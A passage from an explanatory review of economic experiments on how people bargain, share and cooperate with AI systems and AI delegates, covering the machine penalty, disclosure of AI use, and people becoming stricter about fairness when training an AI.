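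Participants who were told nothing about the machine's earnings could have assumed that a person might benefit, but they gave little. Von Schenk and colleagues compared survey answers from the experiment with those of 150 people in a follow-up study and concluded that people form self-serving beliefs about the machine's earnings. This resembles the behaviour of dictators in Kuang, Dana and Weber's experiment, who chose not to find out how their decision affected the recipient. In von Schenk's experiment, the information was already withheld, so participants only had to assume what suited them.

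Giving a machine a beneficiary doesn't always protect it from exploitation. Americans still exploited the AI in Karpus and colleagues' experiment when it earned money for an institution. People may care less about an institution's income than about another participant's, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Bargaining with a machine that may earn for someone

In Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues' *Ultimatum Bargaining* (2024), people played the ultimatum game against humans or algorithms. They generally treated the two alike, but were more willing to give up some of their own money when the algorithm's earnings went to a human.

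*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) studied a longer bargaining game with 78 participants in Osaka. Two players had to divide 100 points, each worth 40 yen. The first player made an offer. If the second player rejected it, the second player made a counteroffer, and if the first player rejected that, the first player made a final offer. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. Over ten rounds, a third of the participants bargained with each other and the rest with GPT-5.4.

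In one of the two AI groups, participants knew that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay. In the other, each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else, rather than what she had earned herself. The AI she faced might therefore be earning money for another participant.

| Counterpart | Average opening offer by people | Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted |
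|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| An AI with no beneficiary | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| An AI with a possible human beneficiary | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI less than they offered a person, and their average offer was not significantly higher when the AI might have a beneficiary. However, they were more willing to accept a low offer from that AI. The AI's opening offer was 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, so responders in both AI groups faced almost the same choice. Rejecting 40 points could not earn them more, because the delay would shrink even the full 100 points to 40. Responders still rejected 18 low offers from the AI without a beneficiary, but only three from the AI that might have one.

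Offers are harder to interpret because they also depend on what the proposer thinks the other side will accept. If both players cared only about money, the first would open with an offer of 16 and the second would accept. The first player could take everything in the last stage, so the second would have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which would be worth only 16 at the start because of the delay. Almost everyone offered more than 16, even to an AI whose points went to nobody. Some of the extra was probably meant to avoid rejection, and the AI did reject about one in six low offers. Fu and colleagues suggest that the first player's strong position also left little room for offers to change when a person received the AI's points.

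Participants could also easily overlook that another person might benefit from the AI's earnings. To avoid hinting at what they expected, Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and left them to work out that someone else's might too. Participants generally understood the payment rule, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions. Anyone who wrongly thought they had a stake in the AI they were facing would have had a selfish reason to accept its offer. Each group had only 26 people, who each responded to about five opening offers, so a few people who repeatedly refused offers could account for all 18 refusals.

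### Guilt and envy

Another explanation is that people don't feel bad about taking money from a machine. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) makes this claim, and *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) adds that people still envy machines. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, guilt roughly corresponds to β, the discomfort of being ahead, and envy to α, the discomfort of being behind. If β falls when the counterpart is a machine but α doesn't, people should give machines less while still refusing unfair offers from them. In Osaka, people without a beneficiary to think about did both.

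The formula predicts refusals less accurately when there is a human beneficiary. It implies that responders should refuse more often, because they could end up with less than another person, but they refused less often. Perhaps they don't blame the beneficiary for the AI's offer, and see that refusing it would cost an innocent person money. The formula can't account for this because it includes only how much each party gets, not who chose the split. Participants also reported less anger and disappointment when they bargained with an AI than with a person.

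People may also feel less guilt about exploiting a machine because they think no one is harmed. Someone who takes 10 dollars that would otherwise go to nobody has nothing to feel guilty about. In the trust game, Japanese players felt guiltier than Americans about exploiting an AI and exploited it less often, but both differences could depend on whether players thought anyone had lost something. To show that guilt itself has an effect, researchers would have to keep the beneficiary the same and vary only how guilty people feel.

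### Does it matter what people think the machine is?

People may also give machines less because they don't think a machine has a mind. Psychologists distinguish agency, the ability to plan and act, from experience, the ability to feel. In an experiment by Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo that manipulated how people saw machines, greater perceived agency made people judge machines more as they judge humans, but greater perceived experience did not. The experiment tested moral judgements rather than gifts, and people might well rely on different things when they decide whom to pay. Experience would probably matter more for giving, because a recipient who feels nothing can't enjoy the money.

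*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to increase cooperation by making machines seem human, such as giving robots eyes, emotional displays or humanoid bodies, and concludes that they have not been very effective. Adding a token player changes who gets the money without changing the machine's mind or appearance, and it nearly doubled people's willingness to share. So a low opinion of the machine's mind can explain why people ignore the machine's own interests, but not why their gifts depend so much on who gets the money.

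*Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, by De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, also found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer. The researchers link this to social categorization, the habit of sorting others into one's own group and outsiders. General dislike of AI seems a less likely cause. For *In bot we trust?* (2023), Upadhyaya and Galizzi had 539 people play the second player in a trust game. The participants returned less to a bot than to a person, but their attitudes to AI had no significant relationship with how much they returned.

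### Expectations about how machines play

People don't seem to hold back to protect themselves from machines they expect to play selfishly. In the American trust game, people expected the AI to cooperate and took advantage of it anyway. In Osaka, predictions of the opening offer did not differ significantly between people about to face an AI and people about to face a person. Ozkes and colleagues described their algorithm to some people as imitating humans, to others as maximising its own gains, and to others not at all, and this made little difference.

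Expectations may matter more in contests. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) reports that people compete less hard against an opponent labelled as an optimising machine, perhaps because they think it is too hard to beat. However, competing less hard is not the same as being ungenerous.

Expectations also matter when people play together repeatedly, because they can learn what the others will tolerate. Makovi and colleagues tested this with nearly 2,000 people in a public goods game. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and in each round every player chose how many tokens to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. A player who cares only about her own tokens therefore contributes nothing, although the group earns most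 if everyone contributes everything.

All the players were human, but some believed their three partners were machines, so the gap in contributions can't come from machines playing worse than people. Groups also differed in what they learned after each round and in whether they could pay to reward or punish individual members.

| What players could see or do after each round | How much less they contributed with supposed machines, in tokens (95% interval) |
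|---|---|
| See the total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See contributions and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See contributions and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See contributions and either reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards or punishments alone raised contributions in both kinds of group, but the gap remained. When both were available, Makovi and colleagues found no credible gap. People who believed their partners were machines contributed 1.8 tokens more than when only one was available, while people who knew their partners were human contributed 1 token less, though that drop could be due to chance. The gap may therefore have closed partly because people contributed less with human partners. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that the difference between having both tools and having rewards alone is clear, but the difference between having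 both and having punishments alone could be due to chance.

Makovi and colleagues suggest that people gave less to machines partly because they were testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. They call this explanation exploratory because they found the pattern only after looking at the data. When only rewards were available, people who received two or three rewards from supposed machines cut their contributions in the next round, while those with human partners kept theirs steady. The pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though players rarely punished anyone.

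### Shared norms

People may also think that the rules of decent behaviour don't cover machines. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that norms of reciprocity, trust and fairness often apply differently to them. If so, people should treat machines better when they think others expect it. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) cite a 2023 paper by Makovi and colleagues, whose title links trust in human-machine groups to perceived consensus about such norms, as evidence that differences between partners labelled human and AI shrink when people share cooperative norms. Wang and colleagues also found a link between students' cooperation and their guesses about each other, which is consistent with this.

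In the public goods game, some groups that saw only the total believed that just one or two of their partners were machines, and they contributed as much as all-human groups. This makes sense if people are generous as long as another person gains. If they were weighing exactly how much other people gained, contributions should have fallen with each machine, because a token in the pot brings other people 1.2 tokens in total when all three partners are human and only 0.4 when one is. People seem more likely to be following a rule such as "contribute your share when you are in a group with people", although this comparison was also exploratory.

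### Why anyone gives money to a computer

Some people give money to a computer even when no person receives its earnings, although someone who gave only to benefit other people should give nothing. These givers may be confused about the rules. If the same confusion also leads them to give money to people, economists who treat every gift as a sign of concern for others will overestimate how much people care.

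*Sharing Money With Humans Versus Computers* (Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three studies, one with a dictator game (468 people) and two with public goods games (313 people each). The studies also measured Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that goes with being fair and not exploiting others. If a gift expresses real concern for others, people who score high on the trait should give more to humans but have no such reason to give more to a computer. Upadhyaya and Galizzi report how the trait correlates with giving.

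| Game | Giving to people | Giving to a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Public goods game, two players | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Public goods game, four players | 0.17 | 0.01 (not significant) |

The correlations are higher for people in all three games, which suggests that some of the giving is prosocial. But they are small, and even in the dictator game the trait accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in gifts to people. Nielsen and colleagues also found that people's behavior with a computer predicted their behavior with humans, as one would expect if confusion affects both. They conclude that both confusion and prosocial preferences play a part.

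In Nielsen and colleagues' studies, people who shared with the computer said they had treated it like a human player. Someone can make this kind of mistake out of habit, even while understanding the rules. That complicates measuring generosity by subtracting what a person gives a computer from what she gives a human. Suppose she gives a human 4 dollars and a computer 1. If she gave the computer 1 dollar because she misunderstood the game, the 3-dollar difference roughly measures her concern for people. But if she gave it because she is used to sharing with people, the subtraction removes part of the generosity it is supposed to measure.

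### Two readings of a low gift

A low gift to a machine can mean quite different things, depending on whether anyone receives the money. Take a dictator with 10 dollars who thinks there is a chance q that a person will get whatever the machine receives. If there is no such person, she isn't ahead of anybody, so the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives her no discomfort. Her expected utility from giving g dollars, up to an even split, is

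10 − g − βq(10 − 2g)

Each dollar she gives away costs her 1 and reduces her expected discomfort by 2βq. She therefore gives only if βq is above 0.5.

Suppose her β is 0.8. She gives half the money to a person, because q is 1, and nothing to a machine that she knows has no beneficiary, because q is 0. If the experimenter doesn't tell her whether the machine has a beneficiary, she gives half if she thinks the chance of one is above 62.5 percent and otherwise keeps everything. She can therefore keep 5 dollars more by deciding that the machine probably has no beneficiary, even though she cares about people just as much as before.

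When no person benefits from the gift, a dictator who gives nothing may still be as fair to people as ever. A dictator with a β of 0.8 and one with a β of zero both keep the 10 dollars, so a researcher can't tell them apart from this choice alone.

With a known beneficiary, q is 1, and the dictator can no longer tell herself that keeping the money hurts nobody. If she gives 5 dollars to a person directly but nothing to a machine that earns for a similar person, the formula gives her a β above 0.5 in the first case and below 0.5 in the second. This means she treats a person less fairly because the money goes through a machine, provided that she believes what the experimenter says about the money and that the beneficiary is in much the same position as the person she would have shared with directly. Someone who keeps 10 dollars instead of sharing with a machine that earns for a bank may just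 think that the bank doesn't need the money.

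## When the AI acts for another person

When a tenant bargains with her landlord's pricing software, the landlord bears any loss. If she bargains harder with the software than she would with him, the reason can't be that no person stands to benefit from her fairness. Any machine penalty in this role also matters more, because it harms a real person.

### ChatGPT decides for a participant

Dvorak and colleagues ran the largest experiment on AI acting for another person, with 3,552 people in the United Kingdom. Five games were played by 2,905 of them, and the other 647 later tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In every game, one of the two players had AI support. In some versions, ChatGPT took over that player's decision at random half the time, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. Both players could earn real money whether ChatGPT or the person decided.

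The five games were the ultimatum game, the trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt and a coordination game in which each player picked one of five planets and both earned more if they picked the same one. When the use of AI was disclosed, the player without AI support made each decision twice, once in case the partner decided and once in case ChatGPT decided for the partner. The last column shows each gap divided by the standard deviation, calculated from the published figures.

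| Decision | When a person decides | When ChatGPT decides for a person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player sends money | 74% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Trust game, amount the second player returns (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 | 0.14 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | 56% | 49% | 0.14 |
| Stag Hunt, cooperates | 76% | 70% | 0.14 |
| Coordination game, picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | 0.19 |
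| Ultimatum game, offer (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 | 0.20 |
| Ultimatum game, lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | 0.03 |

All the differences are statistically significant, and all but the last clearly disadvantage the person ChatGPT represents or both players. The trust game results are nearly the reverse of what Karpus and colleagues found in the United States, where first players trusted an AI as readily as a person, and second players exploited it. In this study, first players trusted ChatGPT less, while second players returned only slightly less to the person it represented.

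Both players in this trust game start with 5 units. The first can send 2, which the researchers triple, and the second then returns any part of the 6. On average, a first player who sends money ends up with 5.55 units if she decides for herself and 5.35 if ChatGPT decides for her, a difference of less than 4 percent. People seem to exploit a machine much less when doing so takes money from another participant, although the two experiments also differ in country, rules and type of AI.

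Dvorak and colleagues consider a general lack of trust the most natural explanation, but say they can't identify the cause. Participants rated ChatGPT as less trustworthy and less cooperative than people. But distrust can't explain why second players returned less, since they took no risk by returning money. They may have cared less about fairness. On a scale from 0 to 4, participants rated the importance of equality to them at 3.26 on average when the other person decided for herself and 2.99 when ChatGPT decided for her.

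The coordination game points to a third cause. Nobody gains from a mismatch, so even a selfish player should try to pick the planet her partner will pick. People chose the popular planet less often with ChatGPT than with a human partner, probably because they didn't know what ChatGPT would choose. Their uncertainty was reasonable, since ChatGPT itself rarely chose that planet. *Predicting the Machine* proposes that cooperation with AI fails partly because people find it hard to predict what an AI will do. Consistent with this, participants who found ChatGPT harder to predict showed a larger gap between their decisions with human partners and with ChatGPT.

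*Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, an earlier version of the same research from 2024, matched participants' decisions to simulate how the gaps affected payoffs. Decisions aimed at people led to an average payoff of 5.06 units, and decisions aimed at ChatGPT led to 4.74, about 6 percent less.

However, players often earned more when ChatGPT took part, because it was generous. It always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and in the ultimatum game it made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. In the first two games, most of the gain went to the other player, so someone who delegated to it could lose both because her counterpart was less kind and because ChatGPT was kinder than she would have been. In the trust game, though, ChatGPT often sent money but returned little, so first players had good reason to hesitate to trust it.

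### A personalised AI and a hidden one

If people hold back because ChatGPT is a stranger to the person it represents, making it more like that person might help. In half of the versions, participants first answered seven either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and selfishness or altruism. For each participant, the researchers used decisions they had collected before the experiment by telling ChatGPT to pretend to be a person who gave the same seven answers.

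Personalisation made almost no difference to participants' decisions. Dvorak and colleagues combine the decisions from all the games into an index, which is higher when people make choices that tend to raise payoffs. For decisions aimed at ChatGPT, the index averaged 0.66 with personalisation and 0.65 without. Participants thought the personalised ChatGPT came closer to the other person's wishes, but they rated the match at only 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.54 without personalisation.

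Participants had little reason to rate the AI higher for following their partner's answers, because they didn't learn what those answers were and so couldn't predict its behaviour any better. The answers also gave the AI little guidance on how to split 10 units, since they came from seven personality questions answered before anyone had seen the games. An AI that had learned from a person's past choices might do better, but Dvorak and colleagues leave that to future research.

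When participants didn't know whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did towards people, with an index of 0.71 compared with 0.69. They did so even though they expected others to delegate fairly often, and delegators in fact handed over 41 percent of their decisions. If participants had averaged how they treated people (0.69) and ChatGPT (0.65) in proportion to how often each decided, the index would have been about 0.67.

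In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people gave little when they didn't know who would receive a machine's earnings. The two results are compatible, because people have an excuse to keep money when they don't know whether anyone else would get it. They don't have that excuse when a person certainly gets the money, even if they don't know who makes the decision.

The design may also have exaggerated the difference between disclosed and hidden AI. Participants answered once when the AI was hidden, but when it was disclosed they answered the same question twice in a row, once for a person and once for ChatGPT, and may have concluded that their answers should differ. Ruling this out would require some participants to face only a disclosed ChatGPT.

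People delegated 38 percent of their decisions when others would know, slightly less than when others would not. They may have expected others to react worse, and they rated open delegation as a little less appropriate than hidden delegation. The rate varied much more between games. In the open version, people delegated 24 percent of their decisions in the Stag Hunt and 51 percent of those about whether to trust. Some people may have delegated only to save effort, because those who decided for themselves had to write a short justification.

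People who let ChatGPT decide for them also ran little risk of being discovered from the decisions alone. When 647 raters saw a human decision and an AI decision side by side, they identified the AI's more often than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, and there they were right just 56 percent of the time. With written justifications, they could identify ChatGPT in every game except the coordination game, because its justifications sounded technical. But the study used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may write more convincing justifications.

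### People presented as AI

ChatGPT doesn't play like a person, so people may have good reason to treat it differently. Godazgar and colleagues removed this difference by using only human players. Their 2,234 participants in the United States bargained in groups of three, and the screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Participants didn't know which label the others saw for them.

In each of ten rounds, a group of three had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. A point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value, so waiting cost everyone money. Each participant received her earnings from one randomly chosen round.

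The table shows average earnings per round, in pence.

| Labels in the group | Players shown as human | Players shown as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three human | 80.5 | none |
| Two human, one AI | 88.2 | 65.9 |
| One human, two AI | 87.3 | 75.6 |
| Three AI | none | 76.8 |

Across the mixed groups, players shown as AI earned 72.5 pence, about 18 percent less than the 87.9 pence earned by those shown as human. About half of this gap arose because players shown as human earned more than members of all-human groups. The game divides a fixed number of points, so what one player loses mostly goes to the others.

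The loss from being labeled as an AI delegate therefore depends on how many others have the same label, so the first people to use AI delegates may lose the most. Suppose three people bargain for themselves and one of them switches to an AI delegate that plays exactly as she would. If others respond as they did in this experiment, her earnings fall from 80.5 to 65.9 pence. If the other two then switch as well, each of the three earns 76.8 pence, less than 5 percent below the original 80.5.

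The gap has two parts, because others can leave a player out of a deal or include her on worse terms. Players shown as human were in the final agreement in 88.2 percent of rounds, and players shown as AI in 83.5 percent. When included, they earned 99.6 and 87.3 pence. Godazgar and colleagues weight each difference by the average of the other quantity:

exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 93.5 pence ≈ 4.4 pence

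worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) pence × 0.859 ≈ 10.6 pence

Worse terms account for 71 percent of the 15-pence earnings gap and exclusion for 29 percent. Even when all three players agreed, those shown as AI earned about 12 pence less. A rule that only guaranteed people represented by AI a place in agreements would therefore leave most of their disadvantage intact. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, by contrast, women earned less than men mostly because others left them out.

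The difference began with the opening offers. When players labeled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. Players labeled as AI made similar offers of 3.23 and 2.58, as one would expect, since they were people who didn't know their own label.

These offers also suggest how much direct comparison matters, which Dvorak and colleagues' design does not show. When people faced one opponent of each kind, the gap in offers was about 0.80 points. When both opponents carried the same label, the gap between groups was about 0.49 points. Comparing a person with an AI seems to widen the gap, but people treat the two differently even without a direct comparison. A player in a group of three also has a practical reason to favour one opponent, since she needs only one partner.

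Experience didn't noticeably reduce the gap. Dvorak and colleagues had suggested that repeated play might correct people's misconceptions about AI. Godazgar and colleagues' participants played ten rounds with the same supposed AI, which was actually a person, and the gap was about as large at the end as at the beginning.

### Does it help to say that the AI acts for someone?

Godazgar and colleagues told half of their participants that their group might include AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. They expected the gap to be smaller with delegates. The gap was 16.0 pence with independent agents and 14.8 pence with delegates. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 0.7 pence, with a 95 percent interval from a reduction of 8.4 pence to an increase of 6.9 pence.

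The interval is wide. At one end, knowing that the AI acts for a person cuts the penalty by more than half, and at the other it increases the penalty by almost half. The researchers also tested whether the change was small enough to ignore, which they had defined beforehand as less than 0.2 standard deviations, or 7.1 pence here. To pass, the 90 percent interval had to lie between −7.1 and 7.1 pence. It ran from −7.2 to 5.7, so the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). It would have passed easily with a different but defensible choice of standard deviation.

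Passing would have shown little anyway, because 7.1 pence is almost half the penalty. The wording may also have been too subtle. Participants heard that someone might have delegated her decisions, but apparently had to infer that she would also get the points. Fu and colleagues' payment rule was similarly easy to overlook.

The experiment also relied on deception. At the end, 9.2 percent of participants said they had doubted that the supposed AI players were AI, which could have made the measured gap too small. The results show how people respond to the AI label rather than to real AI delegates, which may bargain quite differently from people.

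The analysis also leaves out about 31 percent of the 3,249 people who joined a group, because they dropped out or failed a check. Godazgar and colleagues report these losses only in total, so we can't tell whether people with one label left more often, for example because they were tired of poor offers. All the participants came from one online panel in the United States, where people had exploited an AI more than in Japan.

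### What an AI may offer and refuse

People might treat someone's AI delegate differently because they think different rules apply to it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) tested this in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* with 2,658 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate a decision was, and could earn a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The bonus rewarded them for reporting what they thought others believed rather than their own opinion.

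In the first experiment, 1,153 people rated how appropriate every way of dividing 10 pounds was in the dictator game. Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half that a language model had chosen it for her. Both groups rated an equal split as most appropriate. But for every gift from 0 to 7 pounds, people rated the decision as less appropriate when the language model had made it. The difference was largest for a gift of 4 pounds, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. It was not significant for gifts of 8 pounds or more.

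Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people particularly dislike a machine being ungenerous on someone's behalf. But the machine lost almost as many points for an equal split (0.20) as for the 4-pound gift, and an equal split is not ungenerous. People may partly object to handing over the decision at all. For example, a landlord who lets software set a fair rent may still seem to care too little to set it himself.

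In the second experiment, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it was to refuse offers in the ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a language model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to refuse it herself. They also found it no more appropriate to refuse a low offer when a language model had made it than when a person had. This fits Dvorak and colleagues' study, in which responders asked for only 0.05 units more from ChatGPT than from a person.

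Surprisingly, people thought it more acceptable to refuse generous offers, of 6 pounds or more out of 10, when a language model made them. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a delegate shouldn't give away too much of its principal's money. But if the AI offers 8 pounds and the other player refuses, the principal loses the 2 pounds she would have kept. Perhaps people think such an offer is a mistake and that it would be wrong to profit from it, though that would be an odd reason to leave both players with nothing.

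Norms of this kind can't fully explain the machine penalty, because they concern what a delegate may do, while most of the decisions in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment concern how people treat a delegate that hasn't yet acted.

### How large the penalty is

Measured against the variation in single rounds, Godazgar and colleagues' gap is about 0.25 standard deviations. This is close to the gap Dvorak and colleagues found in trust, and somewhat above the gaps they found in most other decisions. Godazgar and colleagues' own figure of 0.44 looks much larger than the others because they calculated it from each participant's average over ten rounds. Averaging removes much of the luck in individual rounds, which makes the standard deviation smaller. Niszczota and Antoniou's ratings of low gifts differ by about 0.3 standard deviations, if we convert their measure with the usual formula for a bell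 curve, but these ratings measure approval rather than money.

In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, the gap in prosocial behaviour was 0.65 standard deviations. The studies mostly used older machines, and their arrangements for the money varied. People seem to hold back less when another person bears the cost, as we would expect if they care about that person. But comparing averages across studies is a crude test, and Godazgar and colleagues couldn't confirm the difference when they tested it directly.

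A small penalty can add up over many negotiations. Someone who loses 6 percent each time because software represents her might do better to negotiate herself, unless the software gets better terms than she would or saves her time worth more than the loss.

### Telling people or hiding it

Dvorak and colleagues' results give a person a selfish reason to hide that an AI is acting for her. Others offer her less and trust her less if she discloses it, but treat her like anyone else if she doesn't. The researchers note that transparency, which rules such as the EU's AI Act promote as a safeguard, lowered payoffs the most in their experiment.

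Disclosure seems to matter less when the AI only helps with the wording. In *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, second players in a trust game wrote a message to persuade the first to send them money, and half could use an AI writing assistant. Telling the first players about the assistant made little difference to how much they sent. In the second of the two experiments, messages written with AI brought in slightly less money, whether or not the first players knew about the assistant. The second players still decided for themselves how much to return, so knowing about the assistant gave the first players no reason to trust them less to send money back.

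Other research suggests that people can lose others' trust even when they only use AI to help with a task. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments in which disclosure reduced trust in people and organisations that used AI for tasks such as communication, analysis and art. In these cases, others are often judging or paying for the work itself, so a professor or an artist who admits to using AI may seem to have done less of it. In a trust game, by contrast, the message is only a means of persuasion.

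In a survey of 406 people, *Observer Perceptions of GenAI Use and Interpersonal Trust* also found that people trusted someone less if they thought that person used generative AI, partly because the person seemed less warm and less competent. But the survey relied on memories of real acquaintances, and people may be quicker to suspect someone of using AI if they already distrust them.

University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* reports that trust falls even more when others expose someone's AI use than when she discloses it herself. The participants who secretly delegated to ChatGPT didn't face this risk of exposure, because nobody found out what had happened in any game until it was over, and they never met the same partner again. A landlord who hides his AI use from a tenant he deals with for years could be found out.

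Hiding the AI also takes away information the other person could use. First players in the trust game had good reason to be wary of ChatGPT because it returned little. Dvorak and colleagues recommend keeping transparency but adding measures such as independent testing, so that people have grounds to trust an AI. People could also learn from such tests what to expect. Participants in the Stag Hunt knew that ChatGPT was deciding but not that it always cooperated. If they had known, even the selfish ones would have had reason to cooperate, because they would have earned 8 units instead of 5.

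## When people know the AI is learning from them, and what carries over afterwards

Knowing that an AI is learning from them can also change people's choices, even when the AI isn't playing or deciding anything. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, noticed that she swipes quickly past some videos so that her social media algorithm will show her fewer like them, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. She and two colleagues tested whether people would also give up money to teach an AI.

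### Turning down money to train an AI

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people play the responder in the ultimatum game online. In the first experiment, 213 participants each answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another participant. The researchers told roughly half of the participants that their answers would train an AI, which they would face in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, these participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group heard nothing about training.

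The second experiment, with 339 new participants, added a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would face. Treiman and colleagues count offers of up to 3 dollars as unfair and higher offers as fair. They show acceptance rates for each offer only in graphs, but their test statistics can be roughly converted into standard deviations.

| Who would face the AI | Unfair offers accepted, compared with control group | Fair offers accepted, compared with control group |
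|---|---|---|
| The participant (first experiment) | 0.36 standard deviations lower | No significant difference |
| The participant (second experiment) | 0.62 lower | 0.47 lower |
| Only other people (second experiment) | 0.69 lower | 0.29 lower |

People who were training an AI accepted fewer unfair offers in every comparison. The gap for fair offers probably comes from the 4-dollar offers, because acceptance of higher offers did not differ between the groups. Whether an offer came from an AI or a person made no significant difference. Treiman and colleagues suggest that participants may not have reacted strongly to human proposers shown only as anonymous silhouettes.

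Participants gave up very little money by refusing unfair offers. The researchers paid them 5 percent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down 3 dollars cost 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If each amount appeared equally often, someone who refused every unfair offer lost an average of 5 cents compared with someone who accepted them all. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, so they may be less willing to teach an AI when it costs them more.

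### Stricter, but not necessarily kinder

In most of the experiments on cheating through a program or exploiting an AI in the trust game, people became less honest or less fair. But when they knew an AI was learning from them, they became stricter about fairness. An AI's role can therefore change the direction of the effect as well as its size. A developer who assumed that people always behave a little worse around machines would correct this data in the wrong direction.

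None of the participants had to divide money themselves, so their strictness about offers doesn't show that they would make generous ones. De Melo and colleagues saw the same strictness in responders who programmed an agent to answer for them. In both cases, an answer affects how a machine will behave later, so people may treat it more like a rule than a single deal.

Adding one term to the Fehr–Schmidt formula shows how a wish to teach could make someone stricter. Let L be the value in dollars that a responder places on the lesson her refusal gives the AI. Accepting s dollars is worth s − α(10 − 2s) to her, as before, but refusing is now worth L instead of zero. She therefore refuses if

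s − α(10 − 2s) < L

If her α is 0.5, accepting 3 dollars is worth 1 dollar to her, and accepting 4 dollars is worth 3. Suppose teaching the AI by refusing is worth 2 dollars to her. She then refuses 3 dollars only when she is training an AI, and accepts 4 dollars in both cases. Her dislike of being behind hasn't changed, but a program that ignored the value she places on teaching would estimate her α at more than 0.75.

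### What people might want from the training

People who know an AI is learning from them might refuse low offers for several reasons. They might want better offers from the AI later, or want it to treat others fairly. They might also like to see themselves as people who stand up for fairness, in which case they need not care what the AI learns. Treiman and her colleagues have varied their experiments in ways that help separate these motives.

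| What the researchers changed | What people did | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Only other people would face the AI | Refused more unfair offers than the control group | They only want better offers for themselves |
| They removed the webcam icon | Refused more unfair offers than the control group | The icon made them feel watched |
| The AI would learn to answer offers, not make them | Refused unfair offers | They want to earn as much as possible |
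| People could skip the explanation of the training | Refused more only if they had read it | Knowing about the training is enough |
| The training had ended | Still refused more unfair offers | They refuse only to teach the AI |

People clearly refuse more offers when they are training an AI, even when self-interest gives them no reason to. Those who trained an AI for others refused about as many unfair offers as those who trained one for themselves. The data can't rule out a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between these groups, so self-interest may still add something. Self-interest alone could explain the first experiment, where the follow-up session paid 15 percent of earnings instead of 5. If that session also paid for one random round, an AI that had learned to offer a dollar more on average would have earned the participant an extra 15 cents, three times what it cost to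 refuse every unfair offer.

Treiman and colleagues also consider reciprocity, in which participants train an AI well for others in the hope that others will do the same for them. A purely selfish person would have no reason to do this, because other participants never learn what she did and can't repay her. Reciprocity could explain a participant's refusals only if she felt bound to do her part anyway.

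*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments and finds that people became stricter whether or not they could benefit from the training. According to Government Technology, the researchers removed the webcam icon in one experiment and people still gave up money, so the icon is unlikely to have caused the effect by making people feel watched. But participants still knew that an AI would learn from their answers, so they may have cared how those answers looked.

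WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, says in the article that people may not have been thinking about the AI's future, and that the task may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### Deliberate teaching or a quick reaction?

In all the experiments where the AI was going to make offers, responders would refuse low offers whether they wanted better ones from the AI or just disliked unfairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) followed up Kool's suggestion in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* and separated these motives by changing what the AI would do. In three experiments, they told some participants that their answers would train an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make in a follow-up session.

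Participants refused unfair offers even when they were going to make offers to this AI later. Accepting everything would have served a selfish participant better, since she would have got the money immediately and taught the AI to accept her own low offers later. The researchers conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

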